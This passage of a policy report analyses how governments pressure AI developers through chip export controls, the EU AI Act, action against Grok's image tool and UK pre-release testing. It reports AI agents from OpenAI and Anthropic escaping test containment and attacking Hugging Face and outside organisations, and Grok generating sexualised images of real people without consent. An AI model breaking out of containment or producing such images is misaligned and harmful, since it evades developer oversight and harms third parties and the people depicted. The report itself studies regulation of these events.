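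Europe's leverage is further up the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government controls exports of these machines. It could hurt the whole industry by blocking them, but it could not target a single American developer.

Catching up would be expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of leading models is multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a budget that pays for one today would cover at most half of one next year. The paper therefore recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their capacity and run models, including open-weight ones, on hardware they control.

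### Threats against a government's own developers

There is no public record of the US government threatening to cut off an American developer's compute to make it obey. The closest case was Pete Hegseth's February ban on commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply most of Anthropic's compute, so the ban as written would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Neither is known to have interrupted service to Anthropic before Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban.

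Officials could also use the Defense Production Act to put the government's own orders for chips or cloud capacity first, which could leave a developer short without any formal penalty. A law that let officials stop a dangerous training run would probably also rely on cloud companies to carry out the order. But cutting a developer's compute would affect all its customers at once, including the military and other agencies. An order about one model, like the June export letter, does much less damage, so a government would probably threaten a developer's compute only after the developer had defied such an order.

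China comes closer to rationing chips among its own companies. Since July 2026, a developer that wants H200s on the mainland has had to justify the number to officials, who can approve fewer or none. Officials appear to have introduced this requirement to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and no report links a refusal to a company's other conduct. Still, because officials review each company's request, they could easily use approvals to reward some developers and punish others.

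| Entry | Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | Washington's remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Avoid the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, import H200s only with approval, and favour Chinese chips. Mostly an attempt to stop, but an attempt to compel in DeepSeek's case. | Provide no large amounts of compute on advanced AI chips to Chinese companies without a licence. An attempt to stop, aimed at suppliers. |
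| Instrument | Private guidance, a summons to Nvidia, then case-by-case import approval. | An interim final rule under the Export Administration Regulations. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Bought Nvidia chips in large numbers. DeepSeek would probably have trained on Nvidia chips throughout. | Kept renting abroad. Moonshot would probably have kept its six-month gap between major releases. |
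| Response | Almost no H200s on the mainland by the end of May 2026. DeepSeek reportedly tried Huawei chips, then returned to Nvidia for training. Companies rented compute abroad. | Nvidia limited cloud firms' Chinese business in advance, and Asian data centres looked for American clients. Developers' response not yet known. |
| Speed | Unknown for most companies, because officials gave instructions in private. | In force three days after filing. Existing services have until February 17, 2027. |
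| Cost to each side | Developers: a shortage of compute and, for DeepSeek, a late model. Beijing: slower progress by its own companies. | Chinese developers: possibly a year or more between major models. United States: lost chip sales, strained ties with host countries and a threat of Chinese countermeasures. |
| Reversal | Partial, from July 2026, when officials agreed to limited H200 purchases. | None by early December. Public comments close on January 19, 2027. |
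| Court test | None. There was no published order to challenge. | None known. |

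## The European Union: the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. One chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and developers have had to follow it since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce that chapter a year later. By early December 2026 it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing its first investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was not known to have issued any fines under the chapter.

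### What developers must do

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Guidance from the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission is reviewing that threshold, which is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 reporting order.

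All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence, biological weapons and loss of control over AI among these dangers.

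A company that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety.

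The Commission's mildest power is to request information. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. When documents are not enough, officials can test the model themselves or appoint experts to do it. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can also punish a company solely for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

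The Commission can then ask a provider to make changes, including to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Officials may first hold talks with the company, and can make any commitments it offers in those talks legally binding.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

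Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. His first claim conflicts with Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a company withdraw its model and fine the company if it refuses. But he is right that a fine is the final sanction. A company willing to pay could leave its model online, whereas the US export order on Anthropic threatened prison terms.

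### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission planned to publish it in May 2025 but did so on July 10, Andrews reported for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

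Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the Code. Under Article 55, a company whose model poses systemic risk and that does not follow an approved code has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission also warned in its guidelines that companies that do not follow the Code might receive more requests for information.

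Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A later list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter, criticising the rest of the Code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path.

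Meta has faced no public consequences for refusing to sign. The two developers known to have received questions about escaped AI agents, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed in full. Meta had also disclosed a test in which its model reached outside systems, but no similar questions to Meta have been reported. It may have received some privately, as Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, would not tell Euractiv which companies had received the first requests in August.

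The signatures are weak evidence that the Commission changed how companies manage risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and Meta published one in February 2025, five months before refusing to sign the Code. Signatories did, however, agree to send the AI Office their frameworks and a safety report on each new model. The Code probably added less than 10 percentage points to the chance that a leading developer would have a written safety framework. It had more effect on whether the regulator would receive the details.

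### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that its models had broken into three outside organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Commission officials said the same day that they were talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

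It first used them in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A year after developers became obliged to publish summaries of their training data, many had published only sketchy ones or none.

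OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the escapes, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Officials wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, helped write the questions.

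Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI and might open them that month or in January. A Reuters report the same day, which the Cyprus News Agency republished in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), relied on Bloomberg and is not independent confirmation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal investigation when headlines in October described one.

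### Whether the Act covers an escaped test model

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes prototypes at that stage. Both escapes happened during testing. Scannell told Euronews that calling an escaped agent a product in service was "a bit of a stretch", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

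Supporters of enforcement have several replies. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial to gather data, which hardly describes a model that broke out against its developer's wishes.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. Under that explanation, a developer that builds a model into its own AI system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. However, the Act generally defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, and a test in California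 does not easily fit that definition.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a simpler rule, under which the Commission would leave the testing phase alone but the Act would become enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That incident would qualify because Hugging Face has European customers. The rule is sensible, but the exemption does not mention where the effects of a test occur.

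The most promising argument comes from Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a company later sells the escaped model in Europe, the Commission could ask whether the company assessed the risk of escape during development. The argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the European market.

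Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said it would need an update if the exemption did cover them. He also said the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately gave companies too little certainty. Virkkunen said on October 9 that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her statement is not strong evidence about the law, because the Commission would weaken its own case by admitting a gap just before opening investigations.

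OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused to answer by arguing that the Act did not apply, then challenged any fine in the EU's courts, but both replied. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face breach. Answering costs much less than a legal fight, so their replies do not mean that they accept the Commission's interpretation.

### What access to the European market is worth

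The threat of losing European sales could give the Commission more leverage than the fine does. Suppose, with invented numbers, a developer sells €20 billion a year worldwide, including €3 billion in the EU, and the Commission demands a change. If the change would cost €100 million a year, the developer would rather make it than risk a fine of €600 million. If it would cost €1 billion a year, paying one fine would be cheaper, though repeated fines might not be. Leaving Europe would make sense only if the change cost more than €3 billion a year.

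The Commission would therefore gain from a credible threat to exclude a model, but it has weakened that threat by asking for more access, because a developer that knows how badly a government wants its model has less reason to fear exclusion. In July, weeks after Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of the US export order, Virkkunen said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans "must have access to use them" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The EU had already spent months asking for access to Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June.

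Developers have nonetheless changed or withheld products in Europe since 2023. The best-documented cases mostly involve data protection law, which lets national authorities order a company to stop processing personal data.

| Developer | What it changed or withheld | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy | An order from Italy's data protection authority | Returned after four weeks with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to training and an age check |
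| Google, 2023 | Kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator | Launched in July, two months after most other countries, with more privacy controls |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Paused training on Europeans' public posts and held back its AI assistant | A request from the Irish regulator | Launched a limited assistant in March 2025 and began training in May |
| X, 2024 | Stopped using certain European posts to train Grok | Court action by the Irish regulator | Made the undertaking permanent |
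| Meta, 2024–25 | Excluded EU companies and residents from licences for its Llama models that handle images | Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation | Kept the exclusion in Llama 4 |

Italy obtained the clearest change in conduct. OpenAI had been serving Italians without an age check, and Italy's order made it choose between changing the service and staying offline. OpenAI may have added some of the privacy controls anyway, since in April 2023 it also gave users everywhere an option to keep their chats out of training. But the chance that it would have made all the changes for Italy that month without an order was probably below 10%.

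Meta's Llama licence shows the limits of using market access as leverage. European regulators wanted companies to offer products that followed the rules, but Meta withheld models instead. Europeans could still use services that companies elsewhere had built on those models, so the exclusion mainly affected European developers. Meta gave little detail about which rules it could not meet, so it is hard to tell whether it was avoiding a legal risk or pressing Brussels to relax the rules.

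None of these cases came from the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which was not enforceable until August 2026. The Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, against Grok's image tool.

### Rules that the EU relaxed

Companies and the US government have pressed the EU to weaken the Act, with mixed results. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice, Bloomberg reported. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused to pause, published the Code and let the duties on general-purpose models start on time. Mistral signed the Code although it had asked for the pause.

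Four months later the Commission gave way on another part of the Act. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The official text of the Act included the package's amendments by July 27, 2026, and the Commission's announcement of what it began enforcing on August 2 does not mention the high-risk rules. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The delay was close to what the companies had requested, but the missing standards were a real problem, and some of the delay might have happened without lobbying.

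The delay did little to protect frontier developers because the Commission's powers over their models still began on the original date. The package also widened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models.

American pressure did not stop enforcement of the AI Act from starting. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act powers took effect within weeks. A tariff threat could still influence a later decision to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, because fining an American company risks retaliation in a way that sending it a questionnaire probably doesn't.

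### Documents supplied and conduct changed

The Commission has been more successful at getting information than at changing what developers do. The table lists its main requests to them in 2026.

| What the EU wanted | Documents or access supplied | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos, before August | Anthropic agreed in June after months of requests | A wider circle of trusted users |
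| Security practices at the most advanced developers | Replies unpublished | None known |
| Training-data summaries and copyright policies | Many summaries were thin or missing when the Commission wrote in August | Unknown since the requests |
| An account of the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes | Voluntary documents, then formal replies by early December | The Commission asked what the companies had changed, but neither their answers nor any finding is public |

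The escapes give a rough measure of regulators' leverage over information. OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts only of incidents they chose to disclose, so without any interest from regulators, the chance that each would have given officials a list of every containment breach was perhaps 10 to 20%. After a request backed by fines, it was perhaps 80%. Leverage, the difference between the two, was about 0.6 or 0.7, assuming the replies were complete, which outsiders cannot check.

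The EU's leverage over how the companies contain their models was probably below 0.1 by early December. Both companies had strong reasons to improve their test environments after their agents attacked strangers' systems, and they also faced pressure from the United States. Bot Mutiny reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on October 14, and that a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. If either company announces tighter containment in 2027, the European investigations will be only one of several possible causes.

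Missing training-data summaries are a clearer test of the EU's leverage, because few developers want to publish them and the US government does not require them. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models, which have until August 2027. But if companies that ignored the requirement for a year publish full summaries for their newer models after the August requests, the most likely reason will be the threat of fines.

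| Entry | Episode record: the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|
| Demand | Sign and follow detailed commitments on transparency, copyright and safety. Mostly an attempt to compel documentation and risk management. |
| Instrument | A voluntary code linked to binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories were promised less paperwork; fines became possible on August 2, 2026. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | The leading US developers already had safety frameworks. They would probably have given regulators less documentation and published less about training data. |
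| Response | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in full, and xAI signed the safety chapter only. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. |
| Speed | 26 companies had signed by August 1, 2025, three weeks after publication. |
| Cost to each side | Signatories: staff time and more disclosure to the AI Office. Meta: the work of proving compliance in another way, with no known penalty. Commission: a late Code and complaints from companies and Washington. |
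| Reversal | No leading developer is known to have withdrawn its signature, and Meta had not signed. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but not those for general-purpose models. |
| Court test | None known. |

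## Grok's image tool: several governments, one complaint

In January 2026, governments in Europe, Asia and North America objected to the same product. X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had let users ask Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real people, and many users had it undress women and children. Because the governments had the same complaint about the same company, this case comes closer than any other to a controlled comparison of them. The comparison is still imperfect because most of them acted in the same ten days, while the company was also getting bad publicity worldwide, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one government's action.

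### The images and the company's first response

X launched the editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could tag the Grok account under a stranger's photo, ask it to show the person in a bikini, and get the result as a public post. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of women, men and children over 11 days. Almost two million of these showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure, and 23,000 showed children. On January 15, 29% of the images of children in the group's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million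 sexualized images*.

X first held users responsible. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Musk laughed at the altered images and praised X's growth in users. A post from the Grok account, which Fatimah (2026) quoted on January 3 in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, admitted "lapses in safeguards". But the chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is poor evidence of what the company intended.

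### The sequence of demands and changes

| Date (2026) | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of January 9 | |
| January 9 | | Answers Ofcom; limits editing through the Grok account to paying users, worldwide |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | |
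| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Hours later, stops the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing, worldwide; promises a wider block where such images are illegal |
| January 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| January 21 | The Philippines lifts its block; Malaysian officials meet the company and lift theirs within days | Agrees to safety measures |
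| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X | |
| February 1 | Indonesia restores access conditionally | Has given a written commitment |
| February 3 | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation of X and xAI | |
| By October 14 | Ofcom raises a fault in X's age checks | Fixes it immediately |

A Downing Street spokesperson said the January 9 change merely made creating unlawful images a "premium service". The January 14 package went further, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* shows that its reach varied. The ban on editing photos of real people into bikinis or similar clothing applied to every user in every country, but it covered only the Grok account, whose posts are public. A second measure also covered the private Grok tab inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which X did not name. Neither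 measure covered the separate Grok website and app.

### Tests of the restrictions

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested Grok after the changes. They gave it clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. With so few prompts, the fall could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. xAI answered Reuters's questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies".

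The reporters also found that the Grok account on X no longer produced as many public images. The worldwide restriction on the account seems to have worked, although the chatbot still made similar images in private. The results don't show whether the country-by-country block failed, because X may not have been applying it in Britain yet. Creating such an image became a crime there only on February 6, after both rounds.

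Wired later found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's own site in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly. Reports from the autumn need more care, because The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the result of Reuters' January test in October without its date, which made it look current.

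### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it in Britain. According to TechRound, ministers said they would support Ofcom in using these powers. But Ofcom warned in February that the law set a high bar for blocking.

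The Act does not fit chatbots well. If Grok posted an altered photo on X, other users could see it, so Ofcom could investigate X for failing to prevent it, but the Act's rules on illegal content did not apply if someone made the same picture alone in the Grok app. Ofcom (2026) accepted on February 3 that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, and could only consider whether xAI should have checked the ages of users who could get pornography there. The data protection regulator's investigation may reach further because it covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how it deployed it.

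Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within a week of opening its case. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). They found that, under certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could still open pornography on X. X corrected this immediately, and Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making a finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In mid-October Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds to accuse X of breaking its duties on illegal content, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

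In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Her private lawsuit could achieve what Ofcom cannot, because the order would apply to the model's maker instead of the platform that carried its images.

### The EU's Digital Services Act and the earlier fine

The European Commission also had to act on Grok through X. It could not yet enforce the AI Act against model developers in January, so it relied on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. They must also send the Commission a separate assessment before introducing a feature that would greatly change those risks. The Commission opened an investigation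 into whether X met either requirement for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

X had filed three annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse images on X as a low risk. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to assess it. If Vergnolle is right about the law, the Commission can prove much of its case from X's own documents. X could reply that Grok is a separate product made by xAI, but that defence is weak because Grok has an account that posts on X.

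The Commission had already punished X under the same law. On December 5, 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for selling blue checkmarks as a sign of verification and for not giving the public enough access to advertising records or researchers enough access to data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. It also proposed changes to end the breaches, which the Commission accepted on July 15, 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). A company can therefore contest a fine and still do most of what the regulator wants. But X took seven months to agree on these changes, while the images on X had spread in days.

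The Grok investigation was still open in early December, with no decision or fine. This isn't unusually slow, since the first X case took two years and the Commission needed more than two and a half to reach its preliminary findings against Meta on scam advertisements, announced on December 3 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By then the EU had amended the AI Act to ban AI tools that undress people, and the ban took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce existing rules.

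### Washington's defence of X

The Trump administration treats European enforcement against American platforms as censorship and an attack on American business. On December 23, 2025, 18 days after the fine, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pressing platforms to suppress American opinions. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate published the estimate of three million Grok images a month later.

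On September 24, 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of extending its authority to American companies that are "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X serves Europeans through an Irish company, so the argument is weak, except perhaps for X's American owners. A Commission spokesperson called lawmaking to protect Europeans a "sovereign right" and did not expect the dispute to affect tariff talks. In July the department had also intervened to support xAI in a lawsuit over the power plant for its Mississippi data centre.

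The filing was about the first fine, and no US official is known to have defended the Grok images, but the filing could still affect the Grok case. A court ruling that limited the Commission's authority over X would also weaken the Grok investigation, and officials in Brussels know that a second, larger fine would provoke Washington again.

American states took the opposite side. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14. In late November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, claiming that it deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company responded with a long statement about protecting children, which was far more serious in tone than Musk's response in January. It also had a financial reason to take the complaints seriously, since it had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460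 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission did not respond when Reuters asked about the images. The federal Take It Down Act concerns nudity and explicit sexual acts, so it probably did not cover many of the bikini pictures.

### Which pressure moved the company

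Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after X had limited image editing to paying users, so the blocks did not cause that change. X made the change on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which is consistent with a response to Ofcom but does not prove it. California probably acted too late to cause the January 14 package. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Commission had taken note of "additional measures" by the company before X announced the package. X had evidently decided on some of them by then, and may have told Brussels first.

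Where the changes applied is better evidence of X's motives than when X made them. X promised its wider block only where the images were illegal, which looks like a response to law. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to limit the block that way. The restriction on the public Grok account applied even where no law required it, so bad publicity or commercial pressure may explain it better. X might also have found it simpler to change one account everywhere, in which case a single country's law could have had a worldwide effect.

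Southeast Asian governments got quick results by blocking Grok. Indonesia restored access after 22 days, when X promised in writing to take concrete steps to comply with Indonesian law (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)). The government warned that it could reimpose the block. The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X made its main changes and lifted the block five days later, when officials said they had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. Because X had already made those changes, the block may have won only an explanation. None of the three governments is known to have published the company's promises, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises went beyond the January 14 package.

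The influence of app stores is the hardest to assess. On January 9 three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Neither company did, but losing the iPhone app would have hurt X more than a block in almost any one country, and a private warning from either could have influenced X without becoming public. X is not known to have lost a major advertiser over Grok in those weeks, and the images were bringing it users.

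Rival chatbots refused the same requests, so the safeguards were feasible and xAI had chosen to do without them. Without government objections, the chance that the company would have restricted the Grok account worldwide by mid-January was perhaps 30 to 50%, because images of undressed children under strangers' posts would still have embarrassed it. Government objections raised that chance to about 90%, so governments' combined leverage was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Their leverage over X's promise of a country-by-country block was probably above 0.8, because X would have had no reason to make that promise without laws against the images. Their leverage over what the chatbot produced in private was probably below 0.2 at the end of January, since Grok was still meeting two-thirds of Reuters's requests.

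Only the repair to X's age checks can be credited to one authority with much confidence. Ofcom found a fault that the press had not been reporting and raised it with X, which fixed it at once. But X gave up little by making the repair, so its response is weak evidence of how it would react if Ofcom demanded a change that would drive users away.

| Entry | Episode record: Grok's image tool |
|---|---|
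| Demand | Stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people without consent. An attempt to stop, which also required xAI to build safeguards. |
| Instrument | Britain: a deadline, then an investigation under the Online Safety Act. EU: an investigation under the Digital Services Act. California: an investigation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines: temporary blocks. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Possibly restricted the public Grok account because of bad publicity. Probably left the private chatbot as it was. |
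| Response | Partial compliance: a worldwide restriction on the Grok account, a promised block where the images are illegal, and little change to the standalone service. |
| Speed | First restriction four days after Ofcom's contact; main changes five days later. |
| Cost to each side | X and xAI: blocked access in three countries, investigations and lawsuits. Governments: loss of the service for their own users and, for the EU, more friction with Washington. |
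| Reversal | The three Southeast Asian governments lifted their blocks. X is not known to have withdrawn its restrictions. |
| Court test | None on the regulators' Grok cases. X's challenge to the earlier €120 million fine was pending in the EU's General Court in late September; Oregon and Virginia sued in November. |

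## The United Kingdom: model testing by agreement and Google DeepMind

Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images because the Online Safety Act covers social networks, but no British law governs the training or release of frontier models. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models with their developers' consent. Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, is based in Britain. In 2025 about 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking promises about testing and transparency. Its response gives some idea of what Britain can obtain without a law.

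### What developers let the institute see

Rishi Sunak, who has since taken advisory jobs at AI companies, founded the institute as prime minister in 2023 and hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year. Four leading developers agreed there to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the institute pre-release access in late April 2024.

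Government researchers later got much deeper access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving them models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer the public, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and tried to get past them. They can learn what a model is able to do by testing it without its filters, and how hard an attacker would have to work by testing it with them.

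The agreements behind this access create no legal duties, so a company that stopped sharing its models would lose some goodwill but would not breach a contract. The government has memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the AI Security Institute reports that each includes a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind signed one in December 2025, along with a research partnership that covers shared data, joint publications and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The science ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) describes itself as an outline of "shared intent".

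Outsiders cannot tell which models the institute has tested. A member of parliament asked in January 2026 whether the institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Hansard.

### Whether testing has changed a release

There is no public record of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of the institute's findings. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* notes that the findings are not binding, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to differences between British and American test methods. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes the modest claim that the tests help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions".

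The institute has had more effect on safeguards. Ticong reports that Anthropic used the institute's findings to strengthen its defences. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

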